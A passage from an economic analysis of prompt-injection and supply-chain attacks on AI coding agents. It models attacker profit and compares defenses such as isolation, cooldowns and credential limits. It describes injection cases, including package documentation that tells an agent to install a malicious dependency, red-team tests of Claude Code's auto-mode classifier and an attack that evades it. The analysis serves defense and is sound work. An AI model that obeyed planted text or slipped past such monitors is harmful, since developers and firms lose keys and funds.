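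Defenders are at a disadvantage when they have to fix each flaw separately. Anderson mentions some ways to avoid this, such as a single fix that removes a whole class of flaws. The possible wordings of a planted instruction resemble Anderson's million bugs, and an AI company that trains its model to resist known wordings may never see the one an attacker has found. Taking valuable keys away from the agent is more like the single fix, because it limits the damage from every wording, including those nobody has thought of.

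An attack that uses planted text also has to overcome several obstacles, from getting an agent to obey the text to turning stolen access into money. Suppose an attempt faces three separate obstacles and has a 20% chance of passing each. It succeeds 0.8% of the time, so an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 55% chance of at least one success. Adding a fourth obstacle of the same kind cuts that chance to 15%.

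The obstacles have to be separate, though. If one stolen token lets an attacker read code, approve changes and publish releases, those three steps are a single obstacle. Attackers can also learn from failure, as the ones who targeted Binance did before they returned through a second engineer.

### Cheap text and shared checks

Posting text is free, but a campaign like the cloned Paperclip skills takes weeks of work. Checking gets cheaper per user as more people share it. PyPI gains about 750 projects a day, so an automated check at $1 per project would cost about $275,000 a year, and every Python user would benefit. Checking new versions of existing projects would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of each company checking separately.

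A changed default can protect just as many people. *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Poireault, June 2026) reported that npm would stop running packages' installation scripts by default. Version 12 made the change on 8 July, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026). It skips the scripts unless someone has approved the package, and records approvals in the project's own files. The package's main code still runs when an agent starts the tests, and letting the agent grant approvals itself removes much of the protection.

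Removing HTML comments stopped every planted-text attack that Nakibly and Babo replayed, and an AI company could build that filter into its agent once for all its customers.

Anything that gets past a shared check can reach everyone who relies on that check. Datadog, which makes a free package scanner, notes that such tools catch malicious packages only if someone has written rules for the signs a particular attacker leaves.

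### Seven defenses compared

Gumbley and Ryan recommend isolation, narrow permissions, activity logs and human review for coding agents but give no costs. The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Defense | Term it lowers | Money | Lost speed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering hidden text | p | Low, and an AI company can pay once for all users | Almost none | Persuasive text that people can see too |
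| Isolation and restricted network access | q | Moderate, for setup and upkeep | Some tasks stop until someone grants access | Anything the agent still needs to reach |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | q and V | Moderate, mostly for setup | Little | Thieves who use them at once |
| Waiting some days before installing new releases | N | Almost none | Days per release | Attacks that nobody notices in time |
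| Approved package lists | N | High | Minutes to days per new package | Approved packages that later turn malicious |
| Human review | p and q | Highest | Minutes to hours per change | Tired reviewers, and thefts before the review |
| Withdrawal limits | V | Low | Delays to large payments | Attackers who can change the limit |

Human review costs the most because its cost rises with the amount of code. In September, Anthropic was making 30,000 changes a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes at $100 an hour would cost $500,000 a day. Reviewing only the changes that affect money, keys or publishing rights would cost far less, but someone has to classify the changes correctly.

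Approved lists have a similar problem. Agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, according to Bloom. If a tenth of those were not yet on the list and each took 15 minutes to check, one computer would create almost two hours of work a month. Companies would save time where several developers wanted the same package. The list also has to cover dependencies, because a bait package can install a malicious dependency that the attacker can replace.

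Isolation costs less per change, because most of the work is setting up the sandbox and its network limits. But developers need exceptions, and each one weakens the sandbox. For example, an agent that can post to GitHub could leak secrets there, as the Shai-Hulud worm did.

Credentials that expire quickly reduce the damage from thefts that nobody notices. If Trust Wallet's publishing key had expired after a day, it would probably have been worthless by the time the thief used it. Narrow credentials also reduce the thief's payoff, because a key to one repository sells for less than a key to all of them.

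Withdrawal limits mainly help companies that hold money. A limit of $200 million an hour might have kept Binance's loss to a few hundred million dollars, if the attackers couldn't raise the limit from the systems they had taken over. But large customers would have to wait for their money, so an exchange that competes on speed has a reason to set the limit high.

### Waiting for somebody else to look

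A waiting period, also called a cooldown, is probably the cheapest of the seven. A company sets its tools to ignore any release younger than, for example, three or seven days and hopes someone finds the malicious ones first. The setting matters because most projects accept compatible new versions automatically, as Decan and Mens found in research cited by *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026).

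Most known hijacks end quickly. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks William Woodruff examined lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that waiting to install new releases could have kept out most of the short-lived malicious ones. These collections probably overlap with each other and with Santos-Grueiro's, and all leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

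Support for waiting periods spread quickly. Willison (2026) lists seven package tools that added or improved a waiting-period setting between September 2025 and February 2026. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Manager Trends* that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, had a default wait of three days by August.

One company's experience suggests that blocking releases less than a week old takes little staff time. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a gate between the company's computers and the public registries that refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković looked at were normal releases of popular tools. Even if every refusal had taken ten minutes of someone's time, the total would have been about 12 hours.

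Late security fixes could cost more. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a waiting period delays a maintainer's urgent fix as much as an attacker's release. Sonatype sells tools that judge packages, but the objection is correct. Pinning a dependency to one exact version also keeps out malicious updates but delays fixes, as a security executive told ReversingLabs. Dependabot and two other tools now partly solve the problem of delayed fixes by lifting the waiting period for security updates once someone has published a warning about the flaw.

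Some attacks get past any waiting period. In March 2026, attackers altered many existing versions of the security scanner Trivy, so a tool that checks only a version's age would have detected nothing new. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* contrasts this with the attacks on axios and LiteLLM, which used new malicious releases. According to Trent, PyPI has since closed a similar gap by refusing changes to older releases. A waiting period also fails if the package tool ignores the setting. After one compromise, the Nx project found that an old version of the package tool pnpm had done this. Nesbitt notes that two major package tools now report an error when they don't recognize a setting.

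Waiting to install a new release works only if somebody else installs or scans it first. Suppose discovery depends only on the number of installations, and a malicious release now takes three hours to find, as with axios. If 90% of users waited, discovery would take 30 hours, well within a three-day wait. If 99% waited, it would take 12.5 days, and everyone with a seven-day wait would have installed the release by then.

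Security companies and volunteers scan new releases whether or not anyone installs them, so malicious packages can be discovered without victims. That makes waiting to install a new release a sound defense against malicious packages as long as someone keeps paying for the scanning. The case for waiting is weaker with planted text. The cloned Paperclip skills stayed up for 22 days after they became malicious, so a seven-day wait would not have helped most users. They had also been harmless for their first six days, so a tool would have to restart the wait after every change.

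### Two defenses in the invented campaign

Suppose 60% of the 10,000 sessions in the hypothetical campaign use a waiting period, and someone removes the text before that period ends. The text then reaches only 4,000 sessions. Alternatively, suppose isolation cuts the conversion rate, q, from 5% to 1%.

| | No added defense | Waiting | Isolation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
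| q | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected paying break-ins | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Expected revenue | $10,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $800 |
| Expected profit | $5,000 | −$1,000 | −$3,000 | −$4,200 |
| Break-even obedience rate | 0.5% | 1.25% | 2.5% | 6.25% |

Neither defense has to be perfect. Once half the sessions wait, the campaign stops being profitable, and this also helps the sessions that don't wait. But if no one discovers the text during the waiting period, N hardly falls and the attacker keeps the full profit.

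A company that pays for isolation cuts its own chance of a costly break-in by 80%, whether or not anyone else does the same. The whole attack campaign would become unprofitable once about 63% of the sessions were isolated.

Rich targets are harder to protect this way. In the version with 50 readers and a payoff of $2 million, the same isolation cuts the attacker's expected profit from $45,000 to $5,000, so the attack is still worth trying. Adding a withdrawal limit that capped the payoff at $200,000 would leave the attacker with an expected loss of $4,000.

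### A measured gap in smart contracts

Some researchers have calculated an attacker's cost advantage for a different attack, which exploits flaws in smart contracts. These are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically, and their code is often public. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) introduces A1, a system that uses a language model to find flaws in these contracts, writes code to exploit them, and tests that code on a copy of the blockchain. A1 reproduced 17 of the 27 past attacks in one benchmark.

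They then imagined an attacker and a defender who both scan every new contract with the same tool and are equally likely to find a flaw first. The attacker takes the flaw's full value, V. The defender is an outsider who reports it for a bounty, which is a fraction b of V. If ρ is the share of contracts with a usable flaw and c is the cost of a scan, the expected profits per scan are

attacker: ρV/2 − c

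defender: ρbV/2 − c

The attacker breaks even at a value of 2c/ρ and the defender at 2c/(bρ), where c is the cost of a scan, ρ is the share of contracts that are flawed, and b is the bounty as a fraction of the value. If one contract in 1,000 is flawed, a scan costs $3 and the bounty is 10%, the attacker breaks even at $6,000 and the defender at $60,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the tenfold gap follows directly from the assumed 10% bounty. With a 50% bounty, the gap would be twofold. The $3 scan cost also looks too low. The paper reports that 95% of scans with OpenAI's o3-pro cost less than that, but it also reports an average of $3.59 for the same model. At $3.59 per scan, the break-even values are $7,180 and $71,800.

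The formula also assumes that the tool finds every flaw, but o3-pro succeeded in 54.2% of runs. Including that rate raises the attacker's break-even to between about $9,100 and $13,200, depending on whether both sides tend to miss the same flaws. The defender's figure rises in proportion.

The gap disappears when the defender owns the money at risk. An owner who finds the flaw first saves the full V, not a tenth of it, and can scan the contract before publishing it, when no attacker is racing to find the flaw. Under the paper's assumptions, that scan breaks even at $3,000, half the attacker's figure. The calculation therefore shows that bounties are a poor way to pay for defense, but it does not show that AI always favors attackers.

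Gervais and Zhou also overstate the effect of delay. They write in the abstract that the chance of success drops from 86–89% with immediate detection to 6–21% after a week. The first range is only the chance that a scan would finish before the historical attack, while the second is the chance that it would also find the flaw. When both figures include finding the flaw, o3-pro's chance falls from 46.5% to 21.0%, so the defender still loses more than half the benefit through delay.

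Scanning has since become cheaper. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025) quotes an average of $1.22 per scan from an Anthropic study. With Gervais and Zhou's other assumptions, that puts the break-even values at $2,440 and $24,400. Anthropic also found in that study that the simulated takings of the best models had doubled about every 1.3 months over the preceding year. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), a test of finding, exploiting and repairing such flaws, detection with DeepSeek V4 cost five cents a case. Lower prices help both sides. They let attackers pursue smaller contracts but don't change the ratio between the two break-even values.

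Exploiting a flawed smart contract pays the attacker immediately, while an attacker who plants text has to get someone else's agent to follow it, and the stolen key may be worthless. The tenfold figure therefore can't be applied to coding agents. In both cases, though, a defender who receives only a small part of the benefit of defending will do too little to prevent attacks.

### Why defenders spend too little

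*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) compares each side's cost of effort with what it stands to gain or lose. If effort costs the defender less relative to the stakes, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. Otherwise, the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. Cheap attacks therefore don't determine which side prevails by themselves. Victims of the TeamTNT group lost about $53 for every dollar it earned, so they had much more reason to make an effort than the attackers did.

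That holds only if the people who can prevent the loss are also the ones who suffer it. Anderson's main example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong. This was almost impossible, and the banks became careless. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Anderson also cites Varian's remark that people may pay $100 to protect their own computer but not $1 to stop others from using it in an attack on Amazon. A developer with a publishing token is in a similar position, since its theft mostly harms the people who install the package.

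When many people benefit from the same protection, each can leave the work to others. Varian distinguishes cases by how people's efforts combine. In one case, only the best effort counts, as when one scanner finds a malicious release and everyone hears about it. The person with the most to gain relative to the cost then does all the work.

As a hypothetical example, suppose ten companies would each lose $50,000 if a malicious release went unnoticed, and each $10,000 spent on scanning cuts the chance of missing it by about 63%. A company that considers only its own loss would spend about $16,000, which would leave a 20% chance of missing the release. If the ten shared the cost and counted everyone's losses, they would spend about $39,000 in total, or under $4,000 each, and the chance would fall to 2%.

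In other cases, security depends on the least careful person. If 50 developers keep the same key on their laptops, any one of them could leak it, so the care taken by the other 49 may achieve little. Varian shows that such systems become less reliable as they grow, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom being careful takes a lot of effort. Giving each developer a separate key with limited access removes this dependence.

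Even a company that bears all its own losses shouldn't spend without limit. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much it should spend to protect a set of information. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending, and L the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. If spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), the net benefit is

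[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. For two families of S, Gordon and Loeb prove that this amount never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, vL.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the company is risk-neutral, can buy security in any amount, and gets less from each further dollar. It also assumes that the company's spending doesn't affect how often attackers try, and it counts only the company's own losses. The University of Maryland (2007), where both researchers worked, described the 37% limit as a general guide. But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found a function that meets all the original conditions and justifies spending almost 50%. Slightly looser conditions allow nearly 100%. Willemson also sees no reason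 to think either of the original families of functions describes a real threat.

The model is more useful for showing what happens when a company doesn't bear the whole loss. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, the expected loss is $400,000, and the best amount to spend is $100,000, which halves the expected loss. By the same formula, the best amount is about $41,000 for a company that bears half the loss and nothing for one that bears a quarter. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise concludes that companies can rationally underinvest when some of the loss falls on others.

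The assumption that spending doesn't affect the number of attacks is especially doubtful for planted text, because enough isolated sessions can make a whole campaign unprofitable. No single company counts that benefit when it sets its budget.

### Maintainers, registries, AI companies and their customers

Unpaid maintainers have the weakest incentive to spend money on security. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, 60% of maintainers said they received no pay. A maintainer who loses a publishing token may be embarrassed and lose some weekends, but other people bear the financial losses. It is unrealistic to expect unpaid maintainers to buy scanners or review every contribution for planted text. It would be more sensible for companies that depend on a package to pay for this work, but each can wait for another to do it.

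Registries can protect the most people at the lowest cost per user, but they don't bear the losses from a theft. A reputation for malware could still drive users away. Both npm and PyPI tightened their rules in 2026, so reputation and public pressure have some effect. Microsoft owns npm through GitHub, and it has money and customers to protect. PyPI relies on a nonprofit foundation, so its budget depends less on how much companies would lose if it failed.

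AI companies are best placed to lower the obedience rate, p, but they also want developers to enjoy using their products. Anderson explained that software makers competing for developers had good reason to release early and add security later, because strict controls made developers' work harder. A coding agent that asks permission too often also makes their work harder. Competition can also encourage security, and Anthropic publishes its resistance to planted instructions partly because the results compare well with its rivals'. But buyers can compare speed in an afternoon, and they can't easily judge resistance without comparable tests.

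Companies that use agents should need the least encouragement to lower q and V, since they bear the loss when their own money is stolen. But they are likely to spend too little on security where the loss falls on customers or on other users of a shared package. Bybit, for example, had far more at stake in Safe{Wallet}'s security than Safe{Wallet}'s own assets would suggest.

### Liability and insurance

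Making someone pay for other people's losses can correct these incentives. In Varian's model, the best result comes when the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply pays for everyone's losses. This rule fails in the case of the 50 laptops, where courts should instead set a standard of care and charge only those who fall below it. For companies that run coding agents, the standard might include isolation and short-lived keys. Varian warns that payments set too high could tempt people to seek injury or sue for as much as possible.

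Current law is much patchier. The European Union's product liability directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but a company can't use it to recover stolen funds. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so an unpaid maintainer generally isn't liable, but a company that builds the maintainer's package into a product may be. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, requires makers of digital products to manage security flaws, and most of its duties start in December 2027.

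The United States had no general federal law on liability for insecure software at the end of 2025, although the Biden administration had called for one in 2023. Customers mostly depend on their contracts, which usually limit what a software supplier must pay. Those limits may not protect a supplier that was grossly negligent. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta Air Lines to pursue a gross negligence claim against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had disrupted the airline's flights a year earlier. That case involved no attack, and it is still unsettled whether a company is careless if its agent obeys a stranger's README, and whether the agent's maker shares the blame.

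Specialized cyber insurance typically pays for investigation, recovery, lost business and claims by customers, but policies often cap or exclude stolen cryptocurrency, which accounts for the largest losses. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A theft from one exchange would probably not trigger that exclusion, even if North Korea was responsible. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, so a company can't assume that its ordinary policy covers an agent's mistakes.

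Insurers could charge lower premiums for good defenses, as they already do for some basic precautions. But they have few recorded losses from planted text to use in setting prices, and many customers run the same agents, so one flaw could cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If one flaw in a shared agent causes all the losses together, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

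## How greater agent autonomy changes the incentives

Developers are giving agents wider access and letting them do more without asking, and these changes affect the attacker's profit in different ways. Fewer approvals and longer unattended runs mainly affect the conversion rate, q. Wider access and the authority to make payments raise the payoff, V. Agents that read and install more each day raise the reach, N, and agents that instruct other agents can raise both N and q. When many companies rely on a few models, the attacker's average return stays the same but outcomes vary more. Better-trained models reduce the attacker's profit by lowering the obedience rate, p, while automated review and isolation reduce it by lowering q.

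### Fewer approvals

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every command and file change unless the user changed the settings, which many did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains. Large business customers still had to opt in.

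The best available experiment suggests that removing a human check lowers q. Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, summarizes a study that Anthropic published with the change. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. The developers may have been less careful than they would be with their own employer's keys, and Anthropic had a reason to publish the result, but neither easily explains such a wide gap.

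Suppose the invented campaign's 5% conversion rate, q, applies to sessions in which people approve each command. People let 86.4% of the dangerous commands through and auto mode lets 11% through, so switching to auto mode would cut q to about 0.6%. The break-even obedience rate would rise from 0.5% to about 3.9%.

That calculation assumes the attacker doesn't adapt. The developers who refused were presumably scattered among the victims, and an attacker could do little about them. A classifier's mistakes follow a pattern, so an attacker who subscribes to the same product can search for text that gets past it, and that text will probably work against other customers too. Willison describes a package whose documentation tells the agent to fetch a second, malicious package before running the tests. Every step looks like ordinary setup, so the classifier has little basis for blocking it.

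Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to attack auto mode in 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But attempts on the same scenario tend to end the same way, so the effective sample size is closer to 72 than to 720. If attacks worked in 4% of scenarios, a test of 72 scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. A few weeks later, Willison reported that Johann Rehberger, a respected researcher in this field, had found an attack on auto mode with Opus 5. Rehberger said it worked about 80% of the time.

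The two results are compatible, since the company tested a prepared set of attacks and Rehberger searched for one that worked. Auto mode is probably a stronger obstacle than a tired developer to an attacker who reuses old texts, but it may hardly hinder one who searches for a text that works, as Rehberger did, until Anthropic finds out about that text and blocks it.

### Access and the power to pay

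Binance's attackers used one of the company's internal AI tools to reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only this step was new and that no other step in the theft needed an AI model. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) puts more of the blame on AI coding, because the engineer whose computer the attackers infected in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool. That is a weak reason, because the infection came from a doctored copy of Homebrew, which engineers install for many purposes.

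Segal's point matters more for the attacker's payoff. A company that connects an agent to many machines creates a route between them that an attacker can use without planting any text. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers after the theft.

Agents that can spend money could change the attacker's business more. An attacker has to find a buyer for stolen passwords, and most sell for little. An agent that can pay could send the attacker money directly, which would remove the need for a sale and raise both q and V. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, describes a service that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade cryptocurrency on users' accounts. The service has no built-in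 loss limit, so users have to set their own.

Agents that buy things are also reaching ordinary consumers. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's competing agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). Like coding agents, these consumer agents read text written by strangers, and their popularity suggests that many people will accept an agent that can spend money.

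When an agent can make payments, the account's spending limit caps how much an attacker can steal through it. Suppose 100 agents obey the attacker in the invented campaign, and 20 of them can each make one irreversible payment. With a limit of $500 per account, the attacker takes in $10,000, the same as in the base example. With a limit of $50, the attacker takes in $1,000, which is less than the campaign cost.

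In early 2026, few agents had much power of this kind. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public API were irreversible and that a person was involved in some way in 73%. Claude classified each action without seeing the rest of the session. The 0.8% figure may also miss thefts, because sending a key to an attacker's server can look like any other network request.

### More reading and longer runs

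Each additional session is another chance for an agent to read text that an attacker has planted. *Our latest work*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity isn't the same as use, but GitHub's count of pull requests by agents grew even faster, about sixfold in six months.

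One attacker's N will probably grow more slowly than either figure, because agents will use some of the new capacity for longer reasoning instead of more reading, and will spread their reading over a growing number of packages. A threefold rise in N per year seems a reasonable guess for text in a place that keeps its share of readers.

The evidence on longer runs is mixed. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so only a small group of users was leaving the agent alone for much longer. The figures are almost a year old, and auto mode has since removed one reason for the agent to stop.

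Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, which is partly right. But the main reasons users gave were that they wanted to correct the agent or add technical context, or that it was slow or doing too much, not that they suspected an attack. People who watch for bad work may still miss a theft that doesn't affect the work.

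Supervision also matters less when the theft is fast. Binance's attackers took 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in four minutes, as Constantin reports, and copying a key from a laptop takes seconds. A developer who checks the screen every 20 minutes won't stop either kind of theft. Long unattended runs help an attacker more when the attack takes many steps, such as finding a key, using it to enter another system and searching there. They also increase N, because an agent that reads 40 outside documents in a session instead of 10 is about four times as likely to encounter a particular planted text.

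### Agents that instruct other agents

In larger systems, one agent may read bug reports, a second may write the fix and a third may publish it. Projects increasingly leave hidden messages for their own agents, which gives agents a growing reason to treat text from other agents as legitimate instructions. If the reading agent includes an outsider's request in its summary, the publishing agent can then receive it as advice from another agent, with no indication that it came from an outsider.

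Suppose the reading agent has no keys and obeys planted text in 1% of sessions. If it works alone, the text never leads to a harmful action and the attacker earns nothing. If it reports to a publishing agent that follows 30% of the bad advice it receives, the text leads to a harmful action in 0.3% of sessions. Isolating the reading agent then fails to prevent the attack, because the attacker can reach the publishing agent's keys through the reading agent's reports.

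The same arrangement can also protect the company. If the publishing agent treated the summary as cautiously as a stranger's text and followed instructions in it only 1% of the time, both agents would follow them in 0.01% of sessions. That figure assumes the agents fail independently, which is unlikely if both run the same model. Using different models would protect companies more, as would software that records where each instruction came from.

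### The same few suppliers

Agents from different companies can share the same flaw. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in four major agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI). *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that none of the four checked that a plugin's code matched the version reviewers had approved. An attacker could exploit the flaw without persuading any model, and switching between the four agents would not have protected a customer from it.

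Greater autonomy makes it more valuable to find one text that works everywhere. In a hypothetical case where everyone uses the same model, a text has a 1% chance of working on every copy. If it does, the attacker earns $995,000 when q is 5% and almost $4 million when q is 20%, while the chance of success stays at 1%. The larger payoff gives well-funded groups more reason to pay for testing.

### The invented campaign with more autonomy

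The example campaign shows how greater autonomy affects the break-even obedience rate, p*. In it, 10,000 sessions read the text and a converted break-in is worth $2,000. Suppose companies give agents more credentials and let them run unsupervised for longer without adding other protection, so q rises from 5% to 20%. In the last column, AI also does most of the attacker's preparation, and the fixed cost, F, falls from $5,000 to $500. All the figures are invented.

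| | Base example | More autonomy | More autonomy and cheaper attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| F | $5,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Break-even obedience rate, p* | 0.5% | 0.125% | 0.0125% |
| Readers per obedient agent at break-even | 200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Expected profit if p is 1% | $5,000 | $35,000 | $39,500 |
| Expected profit if p is 0.1% | −$4,000 | −$1,000 | $3,500 |
| Expected profit if p is 0.01% | −$4,900 | −$4,600 | −$100 |

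An agent that obeys 0.1% of the time is safe from a profit-seeking attacker in the first two columns but not in the third. To cancel out both changes, developers would have to make their agents 40 times as resistant. In general, a campaign becomes less attractive only if

(old p / new p) > (growth in N × q × V) × (old F / new F)

The left side is the improvement in resistance. The right side multiplies the growth in exposure by the fall in the attacker's cost, so several modest changes can combine into a large one. If N triples, V rises by half and F halves, resistance has to improve ninefold just to keep the attacker's incentive unchanged.

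A tenfold fall in F in a single year is probably too pessimistic. If half of the $5,000 pays for work that AI can do, and that work becomes 13 times cheaper, F falls only to about $2,700, because the attacker still has to pay for accounts, laundering contacts and human judgment.

### Whether resistance is keeping up

The figure of 13 comes from Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), which estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In under 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Other estimates also vary widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.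 Costs are clearly falling, but no one has measured how fast they are falling for planting text and profiting from it.

Criminals can also get capable models that no company supervises. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI found a longer gap for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Smaller models that run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. An attacker who runs a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that its developer will notice the work and close the account.

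Anthropic's models have the longest public series of results, and the rate of improvement depends heavily on the test. In the July tests, Shade's success rate fell from 7% on Opus 4.8 to 0.56% on Opus 5, a 12-fold improvement if the settings were the same. The improvement shrinks to about 2.6-fold if we include the answers that an older model gave in place of Opus 5, as Anthropic did from September.

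Resistance improved less against the stronger version of Shade. With Anthropic's probes switched on, this version succeeded in 18.21% of attempts on Opus 5 and 12.80% on Fable 5.1, which came out about two months later. That is a 1.4-fold improvement. If Anthropic repeated it every two months, resistance would improve about eightfold in a year. But replacing the original Shade with the stronger one raised the success rate against Fable 5.1 sixfold, which far outweighs the improvement between the two models.

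As a rough guess, if N triples in a year, V rises by half, F falls to $2,700 and auto mode keeps q level, resistance has to improve a little more than eightfold. If q also quadruples, as in the invented campaign, resistance has to improve about 33-fold. The leading models may be meeting the eightfold requirement against attackers who reuse known texts, but they don't appear to be meeting it against attackers who adapt. Nothing published suggests that any developer is close to a 33-fold improvement.

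Companies can control q without waiting for a better model. The requirement stays near eightfold only if they replace human approvals with something that works and keep keys away from agents that don't need them. Segal says that a disposable virtual machine, a temporary computer simulated in software, costs nothing and prevents the whole attack. That is nearly true for the coding test that infected Binance's engineer, because the test didn't need company systems. But an agent at work needs some of those systems every day, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Default isolation will probably spread first to tasks that need little access, where attackers also have the least to gain.

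### Small companies and cheap labor

Cheap AI labor weakens the protection that small companies get from not being worth a criminal's time. Carlini and colleagues calculated from early 2025 prices that using a model to search Enron's emails was worth the extra cost if a stolen password sold for more than 40 cents. If the model's cost fell 13-fold, that break-even price would drop to about three cents.

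The same arithmetic applies to whole companies. Suppose a criminal needs eight hours of work, worth $400, to attack one small company, succeeds 5% of the time and sells the access for $2,700, the average asking price that Rapid7 reported. The expected income is only $135, so the criminal leaves the company alone. If an agent does the work for $20, the attack earns $115 on average. The price of access would then probably fall, because many more criminals would have access to sell, but such attacks would stay profitable until it reached $400.

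There are early signs of this. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an unskilled attacker who breached 14 companies while the agents did most of the work. The attacker also left large gaps in their own security, so the agents had not supplied the judgment needed to avoid being caught. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korea's more capable groups also use AI, to research targets and deceive employees. Those groups already had the resources to study a large exchange, so AI would help them more with the small cryptocurrency projects that used to be worth only a brief look.

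The main counterargument is that defenders can buy the same labor at the same price, and they do so on a large scale. The OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) credits more than 100 AI models at Binance with blocking $10.53 billion in risky funds and 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts between early 2025 and early 2026. Seven months after that period ended, thieves robbed Binance through its own engineers' computers. The theft doesn't show that the models described in the entry failed, since they protected customers from scams, but it does show that cheap labor protects only what somebody assigns it to protect.

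Automated review also misses flaws. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to check the software of its Coldcard bitcoin wallet, but the tools missed a flaw in how two components worked together. Thieves used the flaw to take more than $100 million, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). Human reviewers might have missed it too, but a single missed flaw can be enough for an attacker, even if review catches hundreds of others.

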